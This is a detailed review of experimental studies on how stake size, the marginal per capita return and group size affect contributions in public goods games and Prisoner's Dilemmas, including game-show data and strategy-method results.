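The most direct test in a public goods game is *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2006; journal version 2008). The participants were 120 high school pupils in Cape Town, who played in groups of four. Each pupil received 20 tokens, and the marginal return ρ was 0.5. A token was worth 1.5 rand to one set of pupils and 7.5 rand to the other, so the endowment was worth about $5 or about $25. Pupils in the high-stakes sessions earned 339 rand on average for a little over two hours, when casual workers in South Africa earned 5 to 25 rand an hour.

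Pupils contributed 34.4% of their endowment at the low stakes and 32.9% at the high stakes. They then played once more in new groups, and this time they could pay to reduce other members' earnings after seeing what each had given. Contributions were 41.2% at the low stakes and 40.9% at the high stakes. Fewer pupils punished anyone at the high stakes (17% against 25%), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

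The averages are very close, but the sample is small. If half of the pupils played at each stake and contributions had a standard deviation of about 30% of the endowment, which is ordinary for these games, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse of cooperation when the stakes rise fivefold, but not a drop of ten percentage points. Later researchers still rely on it. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), which reports public goods games played in 134 Honduran villages for sums that were large relative to local incomes, cites it as the evidence that raising the stakes doesn't by itself raise contributions.

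Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, compared very small stakes with none. They assigned each of 756 Mechanical Turk workers to one of four games, played either for points alone or for up to a dollar on top of a 40-cent fee. In the public goods game, four players each had 40 points, worth a cent apiece in the paid version, and ρ was again 0.5. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two versions and averaged 67.7% overall, near the top of the 40% to 70.4% range found in earlier experiments with the same ρ. This is reassuring for anyone who runs experiments online, but the study did not test larger stakes, such as a hundred dollars.

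Money did matter in their dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a passive recipient. Average gifts fell from 43.8% of the sum when the points were worthless to 33.2% when they were worth money. The public goods game is perhaps less sensitive to whether the money is real because contributors get back half of what they give and may hope that the others will give too, whereas dictators get nothing back.

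*Institutions and Cooperation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a similar result for payment in a much larger dataset of 2,340 estimates of cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas and linear public goods games. Among strangers, cooperation was slightly lower when people played for real rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a game where half the players would otherwise cooperate, the estimate amounts to a drop of about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 8 points to a rise of 1. In the same regression, cooperation was clearly higher in games with a higher K-index, so the proportions between the payoffs mattered, while the presence of payment seemed not to. As in Mengel's comparison, though, the studies may differ in ways the regression doesn't capture.

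Experiments on generosity alone suggest that a small decline at higher stakes is real. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that dictators give a somewhat smaller share when they have more to divide. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) found no significant difference in generosity between real and imaginary money at £1, but people chose more selfishly with real money at £5. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), people decided what share of a lottery prize of 5, 100 or 1,000 euros they would donate if they won. The share fell as the prize grew, but they still promised about 20% of the 1,000-euro prize, which was roughly a month's salary for people their age.

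The trust game is closer to a social dilemma, because a sender who hands over money relies on the receiver to return some of it. In rural Bangladesh, Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud (2005), in *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*, found that senders sent a smaller proportion as the stakes rose, though most still sent a substantial part even at very large sums. Kocher and colleagues' results don't rule out a similar modest fall in public goods games, because their experiment was too small to detect one.

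### Several stakes for the same person

In all the cooperation experiments above, each participant saw only one stake. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) showed each participant three stakes and found that stake size had a large effect on cooperation.

In their first study, 479 residents of suburban Tokyo received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50) and either kept the money or gave it to a partner, who always received double. When both players chose at the same time, 84.6% gave away the 300 yen. Of the people who kept the 1,500 yen, three-quarters had given away the 300 yen. These two figures imply that only about 40% gave away the 1,500 yen.

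The stakes always came in rising order in that study, so some of the fall in cooperation could reflect repetition, which also lowered cooperation among Gächter and colleagues' students. The second study avoided this problem by putting the stakes in random order. Its 162 students played 30 games, each with a different partner, for 100, 200 or 400 yen and without feedback. Cooperation again fell steeply as the stakes rose.

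People seem to have judged each sum against the other sums they saw. The average stake in the first study was nearly four times that in the second, yet participants under 25 in the first study cooperated 47% of the time and the students in the second 45%. If the absolute amount had driven the effect, the students, who played for less, should have cooperated much more. The comparison is rough because only 48 participants in the first study were under 25, but a large effect of the absolute amount would probably still have shown up.

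For a benchmark, 434 of the Tokyo residents also played a single game for 1,000 yen, in which they could give any multiple of 100. They gave 32% on average. Among the 151 who gave nothing, 71.5% had cooperated for 300 yen in the first study, 49% for 800 and 24.5% for 1,500. So cheap games appear to have drawn in people who ordinarily defect. (The two games had different choices, all-or-nothing in one and a sliding amount in the other, so the levels aren't strictly comparable.)

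Yamagishi and colleagues call their explanation moral bargain hunting. Many people want to think of themselves as decent, and one decent act is enough for that. When they see games with different stakes side by side, they cooperate where it costs little and keep the money where it costs more. Ben would have a reason to behave this way, but Anna, who cares about how much the other player receives, would not, because a yen given away produced two for the partner at every stake.

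The effect also appeared when participants moved second, after their partner had already cooperated. This is evidence against the rival explanation that people cooperate for small sums to test whether a partner can be trusted, because a second mover already knows that the partner cooperated.

Yamagishi and colleagues accept that seeing several stakes may have made people more conscious of how they looked. They reply that people also meet cheap and expensive chances to be good in everyday life. That seems fair, but it means the effect concerns how people spread their good deeds over several occasions, and it is weak evidence of how they would treat a single large one. In Gächter and colleagues' eight games, temptation similarly had a strong effect on people who saw several games and none on people who saw one. A recent replication by Tonguc does not help here, because it used language models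 instead of people.

### Prisoner's Dilemmas on television

Television game shows can offer larger prizes than researchers can afford. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied 574 finalists on *Golden Balls*, the British split-or-steal show that Mengel used as an example. They calculated that running the same games as an experiment would have cost £2.8 million in prizes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median was £4,300, at a time when the median British worker earned £397 a week.

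The show also assigns stakes almost at random. Before the final, contestants draw five balls from eleven. Most contain cash, but each "killer" ball cuts the total so far to a tenth. Luck can therefore leave one pair of finalists playing for £200 and a similar pair playing for £20,000.

Overall, 53% of contestants chose to split the jackpot. The rate was 73.4% for jackpots up to £500, then fell to around 45%. It was essentially flat from about £1,500 to £100,000, although we would expect it to keep falling if large sums made people selfish. The drop came at the bottom of the range, where the amounts were still far larger than those in a normal laboratory experiment. Van den Assem and colleagues call these smaller sums "big peanuts", since £500 is more than a week's pay but looks trivial on a show that advertises tens of thousands.

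The effect of the jackpot that contestants could have won supports this reading. The host always announced the highest possible total before the draw. In the early episodes, doubling that figure raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points for a given actual jackpot. The effect faded as later contestants learned from watching the show what a normal jackpot was. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, also found more stealing at larger jackpots and more splitting when the possible total had been higher. Their 286 contestants come from the first three series of the same show, so the data overlap and this is not an independent replication.

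Results differed on two other shows. Cooperation barely changed with the stakes on the American *Friend or Foe*, where the average prize was about $3,500, and rose with the stakes on a Dutch show with a median prize of 1,683 euros. But contestants on those shows built up the prize by answering trivia questions, and people who answer well may also be richer or better educated, which could affect their choices. *Golden Balls* is therefore the better test.

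The show's final is still a poor substitute for a one-shot game between strangers. Producers auditioned the applicants and picked what they considered a good mix of characters. The two finalists had spent the show bluffing and voting people out, and finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had voted against them. They also talked just before choosing. Just over half promised to split, and those who promised were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't. Laboratory players usually have none of this information about each other.

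The audience is a bigger problem, because it could produce the stake effect even if the amount of money would not matter in private. A contestant playing for £200 gives up at most £100 to look nice on national television, but one playing for £50,000 may give up as much as £25,000. High cooperation for small jackpots may therefore show how much people will pay to look good to viewers, a motive that is absent from anonymous experiments.

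The payoffs differ too, because *Golden Balls* and *Friend or Foe* are weak Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which P equals S. For any jackpot, EFF is 1, TEMPT is 0.5 and RISK is undefined (zero divided by zero). A contestant who is sure the other will steal loses no money by splitting, and may as well look generous, whether the jackpot is £50 or £50,000. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector costs ten times as much when the stakes are ten times higher. We therefore can't tell from the shows whether large stakes make people who expect to be exploited less likely to cooperate, and cooperation at £50,000 might be well below 45% in a strict version of the game.

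### Extrapolating from small stakes

Small-stakes experiments are probably a decent guide to how many people cooperate for sums up to about a day's pay, though they may overstate the rate by a few percentage points. For larger sums, the evidence comes mostly from television game shows. The 45% figure suggests that people still cooperate when large sums are at stake, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many do.

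A separate question, more important for testing theories, is whether people respond to the proportions in the same way at every stake. None of the stake experiments varied EFF or b/c along with the amount of money, so they cannot show whether a larger gain from cooperating has the same effect at $100 as at $1. There is some indirect evidence for smaller stakes. Cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation when Capraro and colleagues' workers had 10 cents each, when Charness and colleagues' students played for up to $7, and when Gächter and colleagues' students played for nearly £10, a roughly hundredfold range.

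## Do people give more to a public good when each contribution returns more to them?

In the public goods game, raising ρ, the marginal per capita return (MPCR), increases the payoff from mutual cooperation. Contributions usually rise too, at least in small groups. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reason is harder to identify because a higher ρ strengthens several incentives at once.

In a group of four where a kept token is worth 1, a member who contributes a token at ρ = 0.3 gets 0.3 back and so loses 0.7, while the other three receive 0.9 between them. At ρ = 0.75, the contributor loses 0.25 and the others receive 2.25. A higher return therefore lets someone who wants to help the group do more good at a lower cost. Someone who contributes by mistake also loses less, so errors alone could raise contributions.

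Mengel's indices show how much changes. The last three rows below treat the other three members as one opponent, who contributes everything or nothing.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the giver, per token | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Received by the other three, per token | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.3 | 9 |
| EFF | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| TEMPT | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| RISK | 0.70 | 0.25 |

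Gächter and colleagues raised EFF by a similar amount in their eight Prisoner's Dilemmas without changing TEMPT or RISK. Here TEMPT falls by about four-fifths and RISK by almost two-thirds, so a large rise in contributions would fit any theory in which EFF, TEMPT or RISK matters.

### Experiments that raised the return

Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) carried out the first systematic test. Undergraduates at the University of Arizona sat at computer terminals in groups of four or ten and played ten rounds with the same partners. A token earned one cent if its owner kept it. In the pool, it earned every member 0.3 cents in some groups and 0.75 cents in others. After each round, participants saw how much their group had contributed in total. These are the average contributions over the ten rounds, as a share of the endowment:

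| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 19% | 57% |
| Groups of ten | 33% | 59% |

Across both group sizes, this difference grew from 17 percentage points in the first round to 40 in the tenth. Contributions at ρ = 0.3 fell from 43% to 17% over those rounds, while contributions at ρ = 0.75 went from 60% to 57%.

Strategy might explain part of this gap, since the groups stayed together. A member could give more in the hope that the others would give more in the next round. At ρ = 0.75, she loses 0.25 of a token by giving one extra token, and she recovers that loss if the others add a third of a token between them. At ρ = 0.3, they would have to add 2.3 tokens. Giving to encourage others is therefore much more likely to be profitable at the higher return. But the gap was still 40 points in the last round, when nobody could profit from encouraging others.

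The first-round effect is less certain. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had few groups in each condition, and contributions in single rounds ranged from 0% to 83%. Among groups of ten who had played such games before, first-round contributions were 46% at ρ = 0.3 and 44% at ρ = 0.75, so the higher return did not raise contributions at the start.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, again compared groups of four and ten, and again found that people contributed more when the return to each member (ρ) was higher. Group size had no reliable effect by itself. Larger groups contributed less only when adding members reduced the return to each one. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, later found that the difference in contributions between returns of 0.3 and 0.75 disappeared in groups of 40 and 100.

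Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments also found higher contributions at higher returns, which confirms that the result doesn't depend on one laboratory. Comparisons across studies are noisy, though. Contributions differed by as much as 30 points among the experiments that Amir and colleagues used as a benchmark, even though all of them had ρ = 0.5. Procedures, participants and the number of rounds evidently matter a lot.

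Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the most varied set of games, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with ρ from 0.06 to 0.7. In games where players could not punish each other, contributions averaged 73% of the endowment in the first wave of experiments and 74% in the second. These averages pool every value of ρ, so we can't tell from them whether a higher return raised contributions. They are well above the 58% that the Arizona students averaged at ρ = 0.75, a higher return than in any of the online games. Some of the other features probably explain this difference. For example, groups could chat in some games, and in some the tokens started in the pool and players had to take them out to keep them. Alsobay and colleagues mainly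 studied when punishment improves a group's earnings, and ρ was not among the six features that best predicted this.

### Separating the giver's return from everyone else's

In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) let the giver's return differ from everyone else's. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token paid its giver 2 or 4 cents and each other group member between 2 and 12 cents. This let them vary the cost of giving separately from the benefit to others.

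The participants were 32 undergraduates in South Carolina and Virginia. Each had 25 tokens to divide in each of ten games, some for groups of two and some for groups of four. They made all ten decisions on paper before learning anything about the others' choices, and a roll of a ten-sided die then determined which game counted for payment. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed.

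| Giver's return | Return to each other member | Groups of two | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 2 cents | – | 4.9 |
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| 4 cents | 12 cents | 14.5 | – |

Raising the giver's return from 2 to 4 cents, with everything else the same, added between 3.8 and 5.8 tokens in the three available comparisons. Raising each other member's return from 2 to 6 cents added between 3.6 and 5.6. An extra 2 cents for the giver therefore had about as much effect as an extra 4 cents for every other member. Goeree and colleagues accordingly describe the cost of giving as the strongest influence on contributions.

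Two of these games differ only in the MPCR. When everyone in a group of four receives 2 cents from a 5-cent token, ρ is 0.4, and when everyone receives 4 cents, ρ is 0.8. Contributions rose from 4.9 tokens in the first game to 10.6 in the second. They rose just as much, to 10.7, when only the giver's return went up, so on these figures the whole effect came from the lower cost of giving. Contributions then rose to 14.3 when the others' return went from 4 cents to 6, so people may still have cared about what the others received. With 32 participants, differences between neighbouring games are noisy, and in groups of two, contributions fell slightly when the other player's return rose from 4 to 6 cents.

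In the stakes example, Ben gives because he wants to feel that he has behaved well, a motive economists call "warm glow." If everyone gave only for this reason, changing the others' return would not affect contributions. Because contributions do respond, Goeree and colleagues conclude that warm glow can't be the only motive and that at least some people care about how much good their contribution does.

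Participants could see all ten games on the same handout and compared them, changing 57 of their 320 choices before handing in their sheets. This could have inflated the response to the giver's return, as it may have inflated the response to temptation in Gächter and colleagues' eight-game experiment. An earlier experiment, run by Carter and colleagues in 1992, partly addresses this problem. According to Goeree and colleagues, it varied the two returns in groups of four, with a separate session of 20 people for each combination. Raising either return increased contributions, and the giver's own return had the larger effect. But members of each session played repeatedly with one another and saw the results, so one unusually generous or selfish session could have distorted the comparison.

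### More willing to match others, or expecting more from them?

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, better payoffs could make people more willing to cooperate or only lead them to expect more cooperation from others. We can't tell which from contributions alone.

In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced a "strategy method" that measures people's willingness to match others' contributions separately from their beliefs about what others will give. Each participant first makes an ordinary contribution without knowing what anyone else will give. She then fills in a table stating how much she would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 tokens to the whole endowment. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, a computer picks one member of each group at random and uses her table in place of her ordinary contribution. If the other two members of a group of three gave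 6 and 4 tokens, she contributes the amount she wrote for an average of 5.

In *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) used the strategy method to study the MPCR. In their first study, 936 young adults in Britain took part online. Each was in only one condition, with a group of three or nine, a ρ of 0.4 or 0.8, and an endowment of 10 tokens. After filling in the table, participants played the game once more in the ordinary way, with the same payoffs, and guessed what the others would contribute, earning a bonus if they were correct.

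Half of the participants used a modified version of the method. In the original version, the chance that a person's table will count falls from one in three to one in nine as the group grows, so people may fill it in less carefully. In the modified version the chance is always one in two. However, the computer then works out each member's earnings separately, so group members no longer share a single pool. Gächter and Marino Fages accept that this is a conceptual flaw and ran both versions to see if it mattered.

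About 81% of participants were conditional cooperators, and 5% were free riders, who gave nothing in any row of the table. The mix was nearly the same at both returns, in both group sizes and under both versions, but the guesses and the contributions in the final game changed with ρ. A second study, with 1,200 people, compared groups of three with groups of thirty. The increases below are in percentage points of the endowment.

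| Group | ρ raised from | Expected contribution of others | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (first study) | 0.4 to 0.8 | +6 | +10 |
| Nine (first study) | 0.4 to 0.8 | +2 | +6 |
| Three (second study) | 0.4 to 0.8 | +9 | +9 |
| Thirty (second study) | 0.04 to 0.08 | +3 | +5 |

Doubling the return thus raises contributions by about 5 to 10 points, from a base of around 40%, among people who see only one game. Goeree and colleagues' students, who could compare games, raised theirs by 23 points for the same change in ρ in groups of four. However, Gächter and Marino Fages mention an online experiment by Struwe and colleagues that found no MPCR effect. They attribute the discrepancy to differences in procedure, because both teams recruited participants from the same website.

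Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that a higher MPCR increases contributions by raising people's expectations of others, without changing their willingness to match others. Expectations clearly explain part of the effect. When the experimenters used each person's guess to look up a predicted contribution in that person's own table, the prediction was usually close to what the person then gave.

But higher expectations may not explain the whole increase in contributions shown in the table. If everyone matched others token for token, a 6-point rise in expected contributions would raise actual contributions by 6 points. Most people match only partly, so the rise should be smaller. Yet contributions rose by more than expectations in three of the four comparisons and by about the same amount in the fourth. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but the regressions show a similar pattern. Among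 people with the same expectations and the same predicted contribution, those facing the higher return gave slightly more in both studies and under both versions of the method, by 0.15 to 0.39 tokens out of 10. Only the largest of these differences was even marginally significant.

The tables also changed in one case. Under the original version, people in groups of three wrote down higher contributions when ρ was 0.8. The average entry rose from 3.9 to 4.5 tokens in the first study and from 3.7 to 4.3 in the second, which used new participants. Exact matching would give an average of 5. The modified version showed no such rise in either study, so the result probably reflects something about the method, and it isn't obvious which version to believe. There is a decent case for the original in groups of three, because each person's table has a one-in-three chance of counting and everyone shares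 the same pool.

Another reason for doubting that expectations explain everything is the way contributions change over rounds. If people give a little less than they expect from others, then see the result and lower their expectations, contributions should drift downward. According to Gächter and Marino Fages, Fischbacher and Gächter showed in 2010 that tables and beliefs together predict this decline round by round. If the return didn't affect people's willingness to match, contributions should drift downward at a high return too, just from a higher starting point. Yet in the Arizona groups they fell steeply at ρ = 0.3 and barely moved at ρ = 0.75. Strategic giving could have held them up for nine rounds, but it can't explain the 57% in the tenth. The simplest reading is that people match others more fully when matching is cheap. (The evidence is four decades old and comes from few groups,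 so a modern repetition with tables at both returns would be worth having.)

Expectations also matter when members of a group have different returns. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) compared groups of four where everyone had the same MPCR with groups where two members had a high one and two a low one. Unequal returns lowered ordinary contributions but had no significant effect on the contributions people stated in their tables. Fischbacher and colleagues infer that people in unequal groups were as willing to match others' contributions as people in equal groups, but were pessimistic about what the others would contribute.

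The stable mix of types is limited evidence of stable preferences. Gächter and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Thöni and Volk, which found similar shares of conditional cooperators in 17 public goods experiments with different returns and group sizes. Someone who gives 3 tokens when the others give 5 counts as a conditional cooperator, and so does someone who gives 5, so the return could change how much people match without changing anyone's type. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, second movers could only cooperate or defect, and most of them switched strategies as the payoffs changed. Raising the MPCR changes both of the incentives that mattered there in favour of repayment, because contributors lose less on each token and the others gain more from it.

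## Do larger groups contribute more when each person's return stays the same?

Larger groups usually contribute more when the return to each member, ρ, is low. When ρ is high, they contribute about the same or less. Most social scientists expected neither result, largely because of the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that large groups mostly won't act on a common interest, because one member's contribution makes so little difference that nobody else notices it. He thought that even unselfish people would see no point in contributing.

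In most of Olson's examples, each person gets less from any one contribution as the group grows. A fixed-return design adds people while keeping each person's return the same. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, give the example of cleaning up a public park, which does more good the more visitors the park has.

### Groups of 4 to 100 students

The early Arizona experiments compared groups of only four and ten. In 1994 Isaac and colleagues reported 87 new experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. No laboratory could seat 100 people, and paying them would have been expensive. The researchers therefore recruited students from microeconomics classes, who logged in from campus computers once per round over several weeks and earned extra course credit. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token they kept was worth one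 cent. Ten of the 87 experiments instead took place in a single session and paid cash.

The table shows average contributions, which Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton later calculated from the original data. The gain is how much more each member would earn per round if everybody gave everything instead of nothing, which is 50 cents × (ρN − 1). The last column is explained below.

| ρ | Group size | Average contribution | Gain from full cooperation | Grade points lost by always giving everything |
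|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 18% | $0.10 | 1.31 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 26% | $1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 44% | $5.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 40% | $14.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 43% | $1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 44% | $3.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 39% | $14.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 38% | $37.00 | 0.01 |

When each person's return on a contribution (ρ) was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave far more than groups of four. At ρ = 0.75, group size made no visible difference. Raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.75 more than doubled contributions in groups of four but had no effect in the large groups.

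The gain from full cooperation explains some of this. Groups of 40 at ρ = 0.75 and groups of 100 at ρ = 0.30 could both gain $14.50 per person, and they contributed 39% and 40%. But groups of four at ρ = 0.75 and groups of ten at ρ = 0.30 could both gain $1.00 per person, and they contributed 43% and 26%. Contributing a token cost the giver 0.25 of its value at ρ = 0.75 and 0.70 at ρ = 0.30, so the cost of giving seems to matter as well.

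Isaac and colleagues then ran groups of 40 at ρ = 0.03. The gain from full cooperation was 10 cents, the same as for four people at ρ = 0.30, and contributions fell to similarly low levels. In the one group that played this version for cash, contributions reached zero by the tenth round. So a low enough return does reduce contributions, even in large groups.

One weakness of these experiments is that the software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round. In groups of 100, between 35% and 45% of members were missing in each of the last five rounds. If 40% were missing and the average contribution was 35% of the endowment, the students who logged in gave about 58%. Absence reached 60% in groups of four at ρ = 0.30, so differences in attendance explain part of the gap in contributions between small and large groups at that low return.

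The other weakness is that students gave up less extra credit by contributing in large groups. A formula placed each student's earnings on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible amount for that version of the game, and the top of the scale was worth three points on the final grade. The range of possible earnings was much wider in large groups, so a given number of cents was worth less credit. At ρ = 0.30, a student who gave everything in every round lost 1.31 points in a group of four and 0.07 points in a group of 100. In groups of 40 at ρ = 0.03, the loss was 1.36 points. Contributions were low wherever this loss exceeded half a point and around 40% everywhere else. Students may therefore have responded to the loss of credit rather than to group size.

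The cash experiments partly check this result, because in them the price of giving did not depend on group size. Three cash groups of 40 at ρ = 0.30 gave even more than the groups playing for extra credit. In Isaac and Walker's earlier cash experiments at the same return, groups of four gave 13% and groups of ten gave 29%. Larger groups therefore do seem to give more when the return is low. But no large group played for cash at ρ = 0.75, so the finding that the return stops mattering between 0.30 and 0.75 comes only from the extra-credit experiments.

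### Small groups, round by round

Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) looked more closely at small groups, including pairs. At the University of Nottingham, 364 students played ten rounds for cash with the same partners. Each student had 20 tokens per round and then saw what every group member had given. Pairs and groups of three played only at ρ = 0.75, because at ρ = 0.3 they would face no dilemma.

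| ρ | Group size | Number of groups | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 40% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 52% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 18 | 77% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 71% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 18 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10 | 77% | 19% | 49% |

At the low return, groups of eight gave twice as much as groups of four, consistent with the Arizona and Indiana results. At the high return, larger groups generally gave less, although groups of four gave more than groups of three. The difference between pairs and groups of eight is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

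The timing of the group-size effect also depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.3, groups of eight gave more from the first round, and contributions fell at about the same rate in both sizes. At ρ = 0.75, all sizes started at about 75%, but pairs held steady until the ninth round while larger groups declined, groups of eight fastest. An average over ten rounds does not show this difference, which any explanation of the group-size effect has to account for.

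### Why size might help or hurt

When each person's return stays the same, a token does more good in a larger group. At ρ = 0.3, one token gives the other members a total of 0.9 tokens in a group of four and 2.1 in a group of eight. People who care about this benefit should give more in larger groups from the start, and at the low return they did. But at ρ = 0.75, first-round contributions were 77% in both pairs and groups of eight, although the benefit to others was 0.75 tokens in pairs and 5.25 in groups of eight. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people who already give this much have little room to give more. Even at the low return, the larger benefit did not sustain contributions, which had fallen to 2.7% in groups of eight by the last round.

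Larger groups are more likely to include somebody who never contributes, and the others may stop giving when they see it. Marwell and Schmitt proposed this "bad apple" explanation in 1972. Suppose one person in ten never gives, and everybody else gives exactly what the other members averaged in the round before. In pairs, a bad apple's partner stops giving after the first round, but most pairs have no bad apple and keep giving the same amount. A group of 100 has about ten bad apples, and they pull the average down a little in every round. By the tenth round, the people who match others would still be giving, on average, 90% of their original contribution in pairs, 58% in groups of eight and 40% in groups of 100.

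This matches the high-return results up to the ninth round, where contributions started at the same level in all group sizes and fell faster in larger groups. It also allows for substantial giving in very large groups, which would be impossible if a single defector were enough to destroy cooperation. In the tenth round of Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100 at ρ = 0.75, 37% of members gave nothing, but 15% to 20% still gave everything. At ρ = 0.3, the explanation predicts a faster decline in groups of eight than in groups of four, but Nosenzo and colleagues found no such difference. That is weak evidence against it, because contributions in both sizes fell almost to zero, leaving little room for a difference.

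Bad apples can't explain the last round, though. Pairs that had cooperated steadily for nine rounds dropped to 27%, about the same as the other group sizes, even though nothing had happened in those pairs to make anyone lose trust.

The last-round drop makes sense if people had been giving partly to keep their partners giving. In a pair, a player knows that her partner will see what she gave and can respond to it. In a group of eight, she may think that her choice will make little difference to what the others do. Kim and Walker suggested in 1984 that people in small groups are therefore more careful not to free-ride. If so, pairs should give the most until the last round and then lose their lead, which is what happened.

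Two comparisons with other experiments support this explanation. Li and Noussair's students played in pairs for a single round at ρ = 0.7 and gave only 25% of their endowment, against 77% in the first round of the Nottingham pairs. The students and procedures differed, but the gap is very large for games with nearly the same return. In a 2007 experiment, Carpenter reshuffled groups after every round, so participants had little reason to try to influence one another. Groups of ten gave more than groups of five at both returns, with contributions of 54% against 37% at ρ = 0.375 and 70% against 50% at ρ = 0.75. With only 13 independent observations, neither difference is statistically significant on a cautious test, but there is no sign of the negative effect of group size that Nosenzo and colleagues found among lasting partners.

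Isaac and colleagues used the same idea to predict the opposite. They worked out how much the others would have to add in the next round to repay someone for giving one token. At ρ = 0.30, each of the three other members of a group of four would have to add 0.78 tokens, while each of the 99 others in a group of 100 would have to add only 0.02. If contributors expect a small response from everybody, giving to encourage others seems more worthwhile in a large group. This fits the higher contributions in large groups at ρ = 0.30 and the low contributions at ρ = 0.03, where each of the 39 others in a group of 40 would have to add 0.83.

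The two predictions differ because one assumes that nobody in a large group reacts to a single contribution, and the other assumes that everybody reacts a little. It is hard to believe that a student could expect to influence 99 strangers who see only the group's total. But people do seem to look ahead in smaller groups. In experiments by Isaac and colleagues, experienced groups of ten played for 40 or 60 rounds at ρ = 0.30, and contributions fell more slowly the longer the game was due to last. If people were only learning from experience that giving doesn't pay, the number of rounds remaining would not matter.

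### Groups that play only once

In a one-shot game, players cannot influence later rounds or learn that others contribute little, so a group-size effect could come only from the larger total benefit of contributing or from different expectations about others.

Li and Noussair had 66 students at the University of Arizona play in groups of two, four and eight, with ρ held at 0.7. The students did not see any results until the end. Average contributions out of 20 points were 4.9 in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. The students also filled in tables of conditional contributions, using the strategy method.

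The tables barely changed with group size. Conditional cooperators made up 45% of students in pairs and 48% in both larger sizes, and two-thirds of students kept the same type at every size. Consistent conditional cooperators gave about 0.8 points more for each extra point that the others gave. Li and Noussair conclude that students gave less in pairs because they expected less from a single partner than from a larger group.

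This is plausible, but the experimenters did not ask students what they expected. Part of the increase may have another source, since the number of free riders fell from 17 in pairs to 11 in groups of eight. Because each student played all three sizes, some may also have reacted to the contrast between them.

Gächter and Marino Fages did measure expectations, and used different people in each condition. At ρ = 0.4, participants gave 40% of their endowment in groups of three and 43% in groups of nine. At ρ = 0.8, they gave 50% and 49%. Expectations barely changed with group size, rising by 2 points at the lower return and falling by 2 at the higher one. None of these differences is statistically significant. The margin of error at ρ = 0.4 is about ±6 points, so the results are compatible with a modest positive effect, but not with one as large as the 12-point first-round difference at Nottingham.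 The Nottingham students knew they would play ten rounds together, which may explain why they reacted more to group size.

Goeree and colleagues ran one-shot games that separated the giver's return from everyone else's. Groups of four gave more than pairs in three of the four games played at both sizes. Overall, one-shot experiments suggest that group size has a small positive effect or none, and Zelmer's meta-analysis, which covers mostly repeated games, also found a small positive effect.

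### Very large groups with very small returns

Olson's argument was mainly about groups in which one person's contribution makes almost no noticeable difference to anyone else. A return of 0.30 in a group of 100 is a poor test of this, because each token given produces 30 tokens for the group. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) used returns as low as 0.02. The experiments connected laboratories at four German universities over the internet, with a silent video link to show participants that the others were real people. In total, 5,160 students played for cash, each staying in the same group for ten rounds. The table shows average contributions over all ten rounds, with eight groups in each condition.

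| ρ | 20 people | 30 people | 40 people | 60 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | 11% | 13% |
| 0.04 | – | 10% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.06 | 12% | 20% | 19% | 26% | – |
| 0.12 | – | 26% | 31% | – | – |

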